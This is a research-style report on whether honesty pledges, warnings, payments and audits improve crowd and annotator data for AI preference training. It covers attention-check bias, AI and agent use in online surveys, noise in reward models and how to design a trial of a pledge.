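Checks don't remove people at random. Under all four of Gallup's rules, the people removed were more likely to describe themselves as young, less educated, Hispanic or from the South. Rettig and Blom (2024) found that attention also varied with gender, survey experience and device, and concluded that removing inattentive people is likely to bias the sample.

Suppose half of a sample are graduates, and 60% of graduates and 40% of the others prefer answer A, so opinion is evenly split. If a strict rule removes 30% of the graduates and 60% of the others, graduates will make up 64% of those left. Support for answer A will rise to almost 53%, although nobody has changed their mind.

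Leaving careless people in the data can also cause bias, especially in results for small groups. Someone who answers yes or no at random has an even chance of claiming to belong to a rare minority. In the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, 839 of 60,000 people identified as transgender. Blatte and Schaffner found that 240 of them, or 29%, had contradicted themselves about policing or abortion, about three times the rate in the whole survey. Removing everyone who contradicted themselves increased Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump among transgender voters from 59 to 69 percentage points, but barely changed the overall election estimates.

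This also makes it harder to say who is careless. Researchers usually learn people's age and ethnicity from the same survey, so some of the people a check seems to remove from a minority may not belong to it. Poor data also isn't confined to particular groups. The share of Gallup's Hispanic participants who said they had smoked at least 100 cigarettes was 14.6 percentage points higher than in a more representative Hispanic sample, while the same gap for white participants was only 3.9 points. But on health insurance, the Hispanic figure almost matched the more representative sample, and the white figure was 7.2 points too low.

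Qualtrics advises survey companies to remove people as soon as they fail an attention check, and to keep recruiting until each group is back to its intended size. But the replacements will all have passed the check, so if less educated people who fail a confusing question think differently from those who pass it, their views will still be missing. Rettig and Blom would rather put the effort into writing questions that people of different backgrounds and abilities can read attentively.

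## Can people be persuaded not to hand the task to an AI?

Asking people not to use AI seems to help a little, at least when the request is blunt and mentions monitoring. In the first controlled test, such a request lowered the estimated share of workers using AI from about 24% to 19%, and making it harder to copy text lowered it by a similar amount. But those workers were writing summaries, whereas an annotator who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better submits little more than a click. This makes it harder to detect AI use in preference data, and harder to tell whether a request reduces it.

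### When a chatbot does the judging

An annotator who pastes two answers into a chatbot and submits its choice gives the developer a model's preference labelled as human. Suppose people are evenly split between answers A and B, while a chatbot picks A 80% of the time. If 30% of annotators use that chatbot to choose, 59% of the recorded choices will favour A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model trained on those choices would score A about 0.36 points above B, instead of scoring them equally.

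Annotators can also drift towards a model's view without handing over the whole task. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators did a subjective labelling task. Some of them saw a language model's suggested labels, which they could accept or change. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but they felt more confident, and they accepted so many that the mix of labels moved towards the model's. Testing the model against these labels then made it look much better than it was. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was up to 0.56 higher for some labels than when it was tested against labels from unaided people.

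AI help doesn't necessarily make the work worse. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) asked people to summarise medical abstracts. Summaries that appeared to be AI-written kept 40% of the key terms, compared with 31% for the others, but they were also much more alike. They might suit a developer who only wants accurate summaries, but a developer who wants to know what people prefer, and how much they differ, wouldn't get that information from them.

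Firms that supply annotators look for AI use mainly in what people write. According to Cox, the contractors who review others' work on OpenAI projects watch for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and tasks finished very quickly. They are told not to use AI detection tools, which their instructions describe as unreliable, and not to tell a colleague why they suspect AI, since that would make it easier to hide. This presumably makes it hard for an innocent worker to answer the accusation. Of the three signs, only speed would expose someone who wrote nothing and clicked the answer a chatbot recommended.

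### How common is it?

Estimates of how many online workers use a language model for their tasks range from under 1% to over 80%, partly because researchers count different things. The highest figures come from Mechanical Turk. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West made the first estimate in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They reran an old summarising task on Mechanical Turk and concluded that 33% to 46% of workers had used a language model. A few weeks later, the estimate for 168 workers on Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, was about a third.

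Summarising a medical abstract is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot, so these figures are probably high for online work in general. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found a similar share, with about a third of some 800 Prolific users saying they had used a language model to help with open-ended survey questions. But that share includes anyone who had *ever* done so, even once in 50 surveys.

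Estimates of AI use depend just as much on the method of detection. In one group of about 80 workers in the Prolific research, a program trained to recognise AI-written summaries put AI use at 27.6%. When asked, 15.8% of the group admitted using AI. Only 10.9% had left clear traces, such as finishing faster than anybody could plausibly read and type. The program can mistake human writing for AI, people can lie, and anyone who takes a little care can avoid leaving clear traces.

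Copying and pasting is an even rougher sign of AI use. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% of people in a pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, though some may have been translating the question. For the main study, the team blocked pasting and added several tests for bots, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025). Only 4.7% of participants then tried to copy or paste, and 1.6% wrote a word that appeared only in text invisible to humans. A few participants who passed every test still gave identical nonsensical answers.

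Many researchers rely on their own impressions to judge whether an answer was written by AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers, and 44 said they had seen answers written by AI. Only five of the 44 had used automated detection tools, but 17 had rejected work and 17 had blocked workers. Some honest workers may well have lost pay because their writing resembled a chatbot's.

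There is no comparable figure for people who train AI models for a living. A contractor told Cox that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught", which could mean 1% or 20% and leaves out anyone the firms haven't caught.

### Requests and obstacles

Veselovsky and colleagues ran the first controlled test of ways to prevent AI use in the second part of the Prolific research. In July 2023, they asked 720 workers to summarise a medical abstract in at least 100 words and randomly assigned them to nine groups.

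A third of the workers saw no request about AI. Another third were asked indirectly, for the "best human generated responses possible" and a summary in their own words. The rest were told directly not to use "ChatGPT (or other AI models)" and warned that the researchers would be monitoring for it. Within each third, some workers could copy the abstract freely, some saw it as an image, and some could not copy or paste at all. The table shows the detection program's estimates of AI use, with 95% confidence intervals.

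| | No obstacle | Abstract as an image | No copying or pasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% (21.0–34.6) | 21.5% (16.0–27.4) | 24.1% (18.3–30.4) |
| Indirect request | 28.5% (21.7–35.8) | 19.8% (14.2–25.8) | 19.3% (14.6–24.5) |
| Direct request | 24.0% (18.6–29.6) | 15.9% (11.9–20.3) | 15.8% (11.8–20.4) |

The researchers say these measures cut AI use by about half. The fall they describe, from 27.6% to just under 16%, is closer to two fifths, and it required both a direct request and an obstacle. Averaging across the table's rows and columns gives the separate effects of the request and the obstacle. The intervals here are approximate because they come from the table's figures, not from individual records.

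| Measure | Average fall in AI use, in percentage points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect request | 1.9 | a rise of 3 to a fall of 7 |
| Direct request | 5.8 | a fall of 1 to 10 |
| Abstract as an image | 7.6 | a fall of 3 to 12 |
| No copying or pasting | 7.0 | a fall of 2 to 12 |

The direct request did nearly as well as either obstacle, and the intervals overlap too much to rank the three. But most of its apparent benefit came in the groups that also faced an obstacle. Among people who could copy freely, AI use was only 3.6 points lower with the direct request than with no request, a difference that chance could easily explain.

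It's also unclear why the direct request worked. It was specific, like the best oath in the tax game, but it also included a threat of monitoring, so some people may have been afraid of getting caught. The indirect request was closer to a pure appeal and had no detectable effect. Neither request asked people to promise anything.

After the task, the researchers asked people whether they had used AI and assured them that they wouldn't be penalized for saying yes. Of the 31 people who had left clear traces of AI use, only 11 admitted it. Among people who faced no obstacle to using AI, the direct request seemed to reduce admissions much more than it reduced AI use. Admissions fell from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the program's estimate of AI use fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. Perhaps the request led some people to hide their AI use. But when people couldn't copy or paste, more of them admitted using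 AI after the direct request (9.1%) than after no request (4.9%). Each group had only about 80 people, so a few answers make a large difference to these percentages. Still, a developer who tests a pledge against AI use shouldn't rely on asking annotators afterwards whether they kept it.

The direct request also had a drawback. The published version, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, reports that it reduced the share of key terms that people kept by 5.8%, and suggests that workers became reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract. Annotators who fear an accusation of AI use might similarly write worse explanations of their choices to sound human.

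These results are more than three years old, and the obstacles have probably lost more of their effect since then than the requests have. Many chatbots can now read images, so showing text as a picture is less of a hindrance. But requests may also become less effective. People who said they often used ChatGPT and similar tools were considerably more likely to use AI for the summary, and Rilla and colleagues suggest that as AI becomes a normal part of life, participants may come to see using it as acceptable even where researchers discourage it.

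### Warnings, penalties and promises

The survey company CloudResearch has reported much better results from threatening people's pay. It asked three groups the same open-ended questions. It gave one group no instructions about AI, told another not to use it, and warned the third that using it would get their work rejected. In an undated blog post, *Are Large Language Models a Large Research Problem?*, the company says that the plain instruction reduced AI use "somewhat" and that only 1 person in 100 used AI after the warning.

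The post doesn't give the rates in the other two groups, so readers can't tell how much either message achieved. CloudResearch also has an interest in showing that its participants follow instructions, and one of the two detection tools it used was its own product. Threatening participants' pay could plausibly work better than making a request, but it also gives them a stronger reason to disguise their use of AI, and the company concedes that neither tool was foolproof.

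An independent study may help to settle how much an instruction alone affects AI use. In *Detecting AI-Generated Text in Online Survey Responses*, Buschmann (2026) planned to ask about 450 people to write an ending to a short story. The plan was to tell a third of them that they could use AI, forbid it to another third, and not mention it to the rest. Buschmann registered the study in January 2026 and finished collecting data within days, but the registry lists no results. The main measure is the style of quotation marks, which often differs between text copied from a chatbot and text typed into a survey. This would miss AI use by anyone who retypes the chatbot's answer or whose story has no dialogue.

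A separate message saying whether AI is allowed is also useful, because some people may not know that it's unwelcome. CloudResearch points out that participants might even think a chatbot improves their contribution. These participants need information more than persuasion, so a clear rule could be enough. A rule would do less for the contractor who told Cox that the job brought no joy or sense of being useful to society, since that person's industry already forbids AI use and fires people for it. A pledge appeals to a sense of obligation, which this worker may not have had.

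Rilla and colleagues recommend something close to a pledge. Their list of possible defences against AI use includes reminding participants what researchers expect and asking them to affirm that their answers are authentic. They do not test the affirmation, and they warn that drawing attention to AI could make participants suspicious or change how they behave.

The nearest evidence on a real promise comes from the political quizzes, where students cheated much less after promising to answer without outside help. A promise not to use AI would be just as specific, but paid workers have different incentives. Looking up quiz answers takes extra time, whereas using a chatbot saves time, so a worker who keeps the promise gives up money on every task.

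### A trial that includes data labelling

*Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) is a registered trial whose tasks are much closer to annotation. The researchers plan to recruit about 3,000 Americans through Prolific and roughly 1,000 people from other platforms. Participants will answer questions about probability and their own attitudes, write summaries, and label data. Because everyone will do all of these tasks, the trial could show whether people use AI mostly for writing or also for the short judgements that annotators make.

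The researchers will vary four things independently:

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Basic pay | Low or high |
| Bonus for performance | None, low or high |
| Tools that discourage AI use | Absent or present |
| Sanctions | None, or moral persuasion together with a fine |

That makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 groups of about 125 Prolific participants each. The groups are small, but each comparison can use the whole sample. The test of sanctions, for example, compares about 1,500 people who face them with about 1,500 who don't. If 30% of people who don't face sanctions use AI, this comparison has about an 87% chance of detecting a fall of five percentage points.

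The researchers will also measure AI use more thoroughly than in the 2023 test, combining data on typing, mouse movements, pasting and switching between browser tabs with the text itself and people's own admissions. They chose in advance how to combine these signs, which should prevent them from picking whichever measure gives the most striking result. They will also measure performance to check whether discouraging AI use makes the work worse.

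The trial can't show what persuasion does by itself, because everyone who gets the moral appeal also faces the fine. If AI use fell from 30% to 15%, the appeal might have caused all of the drop or none of it. If AI use didn't fall, the result would be more informative, since it would suggest that an appeal achieves little even when combined with a fine. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to give some people only the appeal and others only the fine, which would double the number of groups to 48.

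The registry entry, last updated in May 2026, lists the trial as in development, with an end date of 31 December 2026. It contains no results.

### AI agents that can take the whole survey

A promise is even less useful if no person reads it. An AI agent, a program that can operate a web browser by itself, could tick a box promising honest answers, and the person who started the agent might never see the promise.

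In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) showed that an AI agent could pass 99.8% of a survey's attention checks. 404 Media reported the figure in *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. Ordinary attention checks therefore no longer establish that a person is answering, though the result doesn't show how many agents are taking surveys.

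Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to count them. They first gave 12 tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, and kept the five tests that agents often failed and people almost never did. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five. On seven online platforms, the share who did was:

| Platform | Failed at least one test |
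|---|---|
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

The difference between Prolific participants and the people tested in person was small enough to be due to chance. The figures could be too high, because a person who pastes in an answer can fail the typing test without using an agent. They could also be too low, because the tests may miss people who use a chatbot for help but type the answers themselves. Annotators are probably tempted to do this more often than to hand the task to an agent.

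*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study linked to Prolific, found far fewer agents. It covered 5,200 respondents and put agents at 11% to 16% on Mechanical Turk and at 1% or less everywhere else. Even the suspicious responses looked more like the work of scripted bots than AI agents. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas real AI agents did better than humans on most measures of quality.

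Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded this study and supplied the detection tool. Two of the study's authors work for Prolific and a third used to advise it. In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people, but Prolific hasn't let outside researchers test it. Westwood, who declined an invitation to join the project, objected that this makes the findings impossible to verify.

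Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about Westwood. In *Reply to Westwood*, they object that he withheld his code, so nobody can check how well his agent performs. They also argue that the debate confuses three things: a person who gets help from a chatbot, an agent that completes a survey when a person gives it the link, and an agent that operates alone inside a survey company's pool of participants. In their view, Westwood demonstrated only the second. The third would also need an account with a believable history and would have to avoid the patterns that companies look for across many surveys.

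*PNAS*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected this reply in May 2026. One of its five authors, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, and another, David Rothschild, previously advised the company. Both co-wrote the 2023 experiment on requests and obstacles, which the reply cites as evidence that ways to detect and reduce AI assistance are "well established and empirically validated". That description is generous, since even the best combination left an estimated 16% of workers using AI.

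Their distinction is still useful, and some early alarms have turned out to be weak. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, researchers who had suspected bots in their Prolific data accept that the response patterns they relied on weren't enough to show that bots were there. Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, argues that people have long mistaken careless or fraudulent humans for bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how his team showed pictures to Mechanical Turk workers with a record of bad data. Of these workers, 96% used Indian English names such as "brinjal" for an eggplant, which suggested that they were people in India. Westwood himself thinks that people who rush for the money are probably still the most common problem.

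The gap between 6% and 1% on Prolific may therefore be smaller than it looks. Zhang and colleagues' tests also flag some humans, while the Prolific-funded study recruited only people with high approval ratings and looked specifically for agents. Neither figure conflicts with the finding that about a third of workers used AI to write a summary, because most of those workers were probably people using a chatbot rather than agents.

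Cost is one reason to expect few AI agents in low-paying surveys. Zhang and colleagues commissioned an agent from an expert who knew all their tests in advance, and none of the tests caught it. But the agent cost $6.23 to complete each survey, which paid only $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, find this protection "not very reassuring" because the cost of running agents has fallen quickly. Cost protects expert annotation even less, since a single task can pay far more than a dollar.

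Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect companies to turn to video, eye tracking and other physical evidence that a person is present. These measures would make it harder to send an agent, but they would drive away people who have reason to avoid surveillance, such as undocumented workers and political minorities. A developer that wants feedback from a broad public could lose some of the people it most needs to hear from. A camera on an annotator's face also wouldn't show whether the annotator chose between two answers or copied the choice from a chatbot on a nearby phone.

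## Would more honest or careful annotators give better preference data?

More careful annotators would make preference data less noisy, though the gain would probably be modest. If a pledge cut the share of random answers from 20% to about 13%, the effect would be similar to collecting 17% more data. A pledge would do less to reduce mistakes that many annotators share, and it can't help people who read both answers and have no preference between them.

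These are inferences, because no published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to an honesty pledge, a sincerity prime or a commitment request before they compared AI answers. Promises have reduced lying for money among people who knew the truth and could profit from hiding it, but few annotators are in that position when they compare two answers.

### The closest experiments

*But You Promised* (Elmalech and Grosz, 2017) tested promises on a task with no right answer. The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers 20 cents to look at 20 pictures of artificial grass and choose the most natural-looking one. They told workers to view every picture before choosing, but the links weren't clickable, so opening each one took a little effort. Only 49% of the workers who made no promise opened all 20.

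Other workers first promised to complete the task exactly as described. Of those who recorded the promise in their own voice, 70% opened every picture. Hearing the promise read out and clicking to agree worked about as well (68%), but ticking a box next to the written promise had no clear effect. Making another group stay on the page for at least three minutes didn't make them more likely to open every picture.

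Everyone had to make some kind of recording, so reluctance to use a microphone can't explain the results. But each group had only about 50 people, and the true gain from a spoken promise, measured at 21 percentage points, could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 40. The experiment also measured effort rather than truthfulness, since a worker could open all 20 pictures and then choose at random. The result for the tick box is discouraging because that is the easiest pledge to add to an annotation platform. Elmalech and Grosz also warn that spoken promises might lose their effect if workers had to make them all the time.

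A second experiment involved preference data, but its prime was unrelated to honesty. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of clips of a self-driving car, one faster and one more cautious, and asked which they preferred. Beforehand, some people watched a video of the car driving well, some watched it crash, and some watched neither. Those who saw the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who saw the good driving, although neither group differed clearly from those who saw no video. The analysis covered 138 of the 259 participants, mainly because many failed attention checks, and used only the answers they were extremely confident about.

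The preferences in that experiment could change without anyone lying or being careless, because the groups had different ideas of what the car could do, and those ideas affect which choice is best. A short route along a cliff edge suits a perfect driver but could kill a clumsy one. Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent that acted at random half the time. When they trained it on preferences based on flawless behaviour, it scored −8.45 on average, compared with −7.36 when the preferences were based on the right amount of clumsiness. An honest, careful annotator who overestimates a model can still train it badly. A pledge wouldn't help with this, but showing annotators how the model really behaves would.

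Telling people why their work matters may not help much either. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), workers marked the positions of cells in images. Giving the task a meaningful purpose did not greatly improve accuracy, but accuracy was 7.2% lower among workers who knew nobody would check their labels. Perhaps people take reasonable care as long as they believe somebody will use the result, and telling them the work is important adds little.

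### What random answers do to a reward model

Carelessness is the easiest problem to put into numbers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that an annotator treats each pair of answers either carefully or carelessly. A careful annotator chooses answer A with probability p, the share of people who would prefer A if they all read properly. A careless annotator in effect flips a coin. If c is the share of careless answers, the share of recorded choices that favour A is

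q = (1 − c)p + c/2.

If 80% of careful readers prefer response A to response B and 20% of answers are random, A gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 74% of the recorded choices. If a pledge reduced the random answers by a third, A would get 76%.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between the two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that people choose A:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(q / (1 − q)).

| Random answers | Recorded choices for A | Gap between the scores |
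|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.39 |
| 13.3% | 76% | 1.15 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |

The pledge would restore a little under a third of the gap that carelessness had removed, but this assumes the pledge works quite well. In the large Gallup survey trial, neither commitment request clearly reduced carelessness.

Random answers shrink A's lead but don't reverse it. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives

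q − ½ = (1 − c)(p − ½),

so 20% random answers remove 20% of A's lead over an even split. The developer can make up for this by collecting more data. For two answers that people like almost equally, identifying the favourite with the same confidence takes about 1/(1 − c)² times as many choices. That is 1.56 times as many when 20% of answers are random and 1.33 times as many when 13.3% are. Without the pledge, the developer would therefore need about 17% more choices. Avoiding that cost is worthwhile if the pledge takes a few seconds, but a developer could also simply buy the extra answers.

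Random answers distort the scores most when people nearly all agree. If 99% of careful readers prefer a safe answer to a dangerous one, the true gap in scores is 4.6, but making 20% of the answers random reduces it to 2.1. The dangerous answer will get at least 10% of the choices, however bad it is. A reward model trained on such data would underestimate how strongly people reject the worst answers.

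It's hard to say how many answers are random in practice. Liu and colleagues cite research that found more than 20% noise in many preference datasets, but that figure isn't the same as c. A coin flip matches the choice a person would have made about half the time, so 20% random answers produce only about 10% wrong ones. Some of what researchers count as noise may also be honest disagreement. And a promise can't remove some causes of carelessness, such as the exhaustion and lack of expertise that Liu and colleagues mention.

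### Errors that more data cannot remove

Real annotators who don't read the answers seldom choose at random. They may always click the answer on the left, or the longer one. If the platform shuffles the positions, always clicking left has the same effect as choosing at random, but always clicking the longer answer biases the data toward longer answers.

Suppose 60% of careful readers prefer the shorter of two answers, but a fifth of annotators always click the longer one. The shorter answer will get only 48% of the choices, so the longer one will appear to be the favourite. A developer who collects 100 choices might still get the right order by luck, but with 100,000 they will almost certainly get it wrong. More data averages out random errors, but these errors all favour the longer answer, so more data only makes the developer more confident in the wrong order.

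A pledge could help if these annotators know they are taking a shortcut, particularly if the pledge names that shortcut. It won't help if they read both answers and sincerely mistake length for quality. A pledge might even introduce a shared bias, just as the commitment request seemed to lead educated survey respondents to give more flattering answers. Annotators who deliberately choose the worse answer are a separate problem, and each of them reduces A's lead by twice as much as someone who guesses.

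Annotators can also disagree because they are answering different questions. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used a game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for every coin and earns 50 points for reaching its destination. People saw two short stretches of driving and chose the one they preferred. If one stretch had collected more points so far but the other was on a better route to the destination, an honest person could reasonably choose either.

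The researchers randomly assigned people to learn one of these two ways of judging or neither, with ten people in each group. Both kinds of training made people's choices fit the method they had learned. They then trained reward functions on the choices and checked how well a vehicle following those functions would drive. Teaching people to judge the quality of the decisions led to near-perfect driving more often than no training did, but teaching them to count points led to comparatively poor driving.

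When people learned a method in one game and applied it in another, only the simpler method, counting points, carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the harder method had tired people out. In a further experiment, changing only the wording of the question also made choices fit the intended method better, though the effect was clear only in some settings. These tasks differ greatly from comparing two chatbot answers, but they show that clearer instructions can change both what people choose and what a model learns from those choices, which nobody has yet shown for a pledge.

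### Three ratings for one greeting

Ghafouri and colleagues asked the more basic question of whether annotators' answers reflect preferences at all. They analysed two existing datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers mainly tested whether the same person rated similar items similarly, and they counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent.

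By this standard, people were inconsistent on 20% of 683 similar pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms. The PRISM figure probably overstates the problem, because only 65 of its 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical answers. Different answers may deserve different ratings even if the prompts are the same.

The researchers therefore examined 44 cases in which one person had rated the same answer twice, from the same model and to the same prompt, with scores at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. They sorted the cases by the most likely explanation.

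| Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person had no preference | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the person formed an opinion on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact: the person misread or misunderstood | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words, rated 47 and 1 |
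| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply that agreed with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

A constructed preference can be sincere. Someone may like the reply about Kanye West when thinking about balance, then find it evasive on another day. The researchers labelled all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but this is partly a matter of definition, because they used that label when they could think of no plausible reason to prefer one rating over another. They examined only inconsistent ratings, so the table doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

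PluriHarms tested whether wording changed people's judgements, using three pairs of prompts that seemed to ask for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a very similar request. But the first request's average rating was also 15 points higher, so annotators may have seen a real difference between the two. A pair about finding weaknesses in software is better evidence, because 22% of people rated the two prompts more than 30 points apart even though the average ratings differed by only about one point.

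### Does inconsistency change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent annotators affect the overall results. For each person, they divided how much the ratings varied within a PluriHarms theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by how much they varied across random sets of that person's ratings. Most people scored below 1, meaning they were more consistent within a theme than across random prompts, and there was no separate cluster of bad annotators.

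The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. The paper's abstract wrongly describes this gap as the shift caused by filtering out inconsistent annotators. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

The paper also reports that, in simulated panels of five annotators, filtering changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn only from the more consistent half of annotators reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. A panel of five can easily split three to two, so some verdicts would probably change whichever annotators were left out. Removing a random half would show how many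 of the changes are due to inconsistency.

The ratio itself also has a problem, because the prompts within a theme differ and some may really be more harmful than others. One person might rate every prompt about cruelty to animals at about 90, while another gives 95 to a request for ways to hurt a cat and 10 to a question about how to recognise abuse. The second person has made a sensible distinction but will tend to look less consistent. This could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness, since people who rate everything as harmful have little room for variation.

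These findings are good evidence that some annotators give very unstable ratings, but weaker evidence that removing those annotators would make the data more truthful. The findings also don't show that removing them would improve a model, which Ghafouri and colleagues call an open question.

The researchers argue that carelessness doesn't explain the instability, because the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and the kind of content. If carelessness were the cause, a pledge might help. The researchers also found that age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting different kinds of people.

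### Sincerity cannot supply an opinion

Survey researchers have known about non-attitudes since the 1960s. Many people without an opinion on a question answer it anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, the political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people asked the same political questions at different times often gave barely related answers.

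The noise formula shows why a pledge can't fix this. If people have no preference between two answers, p is one half, so q is also one half whatever the value of c, and reducing carelessness from 20% to zero doesn't change q.

Survey results often change a lot when people can say they don't know. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend adding options such as "unsure" to annotation forms and not penalising people who use them. They also suggest replacing vague criteria with concrete ones, because one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Annotators who pledge to choose A or B only when they prefer one might be more willing to use the "unsure" option.

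The main objection to this is that people who contradict themselves may be torn between two things they value, such as frankness and tact. They might choose the frank answer one day and the tactful one another. If they choose the frank answer three times out of four, they have a real but weak preference for it, which the Bradley–Terry model can represent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such choices can be reasonable, but they worry that the same inconsistency can come from people who have no preference or who are reacting to the wording or order of the answers.

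Repeating questions does little to distinguish annotators who are torn from those who answer at random. Someone who independently chooses A 75% of the time will contradict themselves on 37.5% of repeated pairs (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), while someone who flips a coin will do so on 50%. Over 20 repeated pairs, that is seven or eight contradictions compared with ten, a difference that chance could easily produce. A developer who removed the most inconsistent annotators would lose many who were torn, and the model would then learn that close questions have clear answers.

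Pairs with an obviously better answer are more useful for finding careless annotators. An annotator who is torn between frankness and tact will still reject nonsense, while one who is guessing will choose it half the time. These pairs don't distinguish annotators who are torn from those who are indifferent, and that may not always be possible.

### How to test a pledge

A good trial would randomly assign annotators, not individual tasks, because a promise made for one task can affect how someone does the next. One group could copy out a specific promise, such as "I will read both answers to the end before I choose", a second the same words phrased as an instruction, and a third an unrelated sentence of similar length. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of promising, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the instruction alone. All three groups should judge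 the same pairs of answers, and the researchers should report how many people in each group quit.

Some pairs should appear twice, with the order of the answers reversed. Someone who always clicks on the left would look consistent if the order stayed the same but would contradict themselves whenever it was reversed. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of the items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't remember their answer. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, which at a rate of 5% means at least 300 items each. Comparing groups takes fewer repeats per person because it doesn't require a reliable score for each annotator.

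The trial would also need to be large. Suppose that, for each pair of answers in the trial, 80% of careful readers prefer the same one, and a separate panel has already identified it. If the pledge raised the share of annotators who choose that answer from 74% to 76%, the trial would need about 7,350 independent judgements per group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the pledge reduced random choices by only a tenth, the share would rise by 0.6 points, and the trial would need about 83,000 judgements per group.

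Judgements by the same person aren't independent, since a careless annotator is likely to be careless repeatedly. If each annotator makes m judgements and ρ is the correlation between them, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many judgements as it would if they were independent. The table shows how many annotators each group needs to detect the rise from 74% to 76%.

| Correlation (ρ) | 20 judgements each | 100 judgements each |
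|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | 74 |
| 0.01 | 438 | 147 |
| 0.05 | 717 | 438 |

The correlation depends on how carelessness is spread among the annotators. It could be close to zero if everyone guesses a fifth of the time, but it is about 0.07 if a fifth of the annotators always guess and the rest never do. This matters for the delivery vehicle experiment, because its statistical tests compared hundreds of individual choices made by only ten people in each trained group. The results are therefore less certain than the number of choices suggests.

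The trial would need about a seventh as many judgements if it used obvious pairs, where every careful reader prefers the same answer. With these pairs, a fall in random choices from 20% to 13.3% raises the share of correct choices from 90% to 93.3%, and detecting this takes about 1,075 independent judgements per group. But a pledge might help people spot nonsense without making them any better at comparing two good answers, so the trial should include both obvious pairs and pairs of good answers.

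The last step is to train a separate reward model on an equal number of choices from each group and measure how often each model predicts preferences it hasn't seen. This step is important because, as *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) points out, the link between annotation quality and the final model's performance is unclear. The researchers should test every reward model on the same choices, made by careful people outside the trial. If they tested each model on its own group's choices, two identical models that always picked the more popular answer would score 74% in one group and 76% in the other.

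## Do payments and audits work better than promises?

Payments and audits can give annotators a stronger reason to be careful than promises can, but only where the developer can measure how careful they were. That is hard when annotators are asked which answer they prefer. Researchers have proved a lot about how payment schemes would work on ideal annotators, but they have tested much less of this theory on real ones.

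### What the worker can lose

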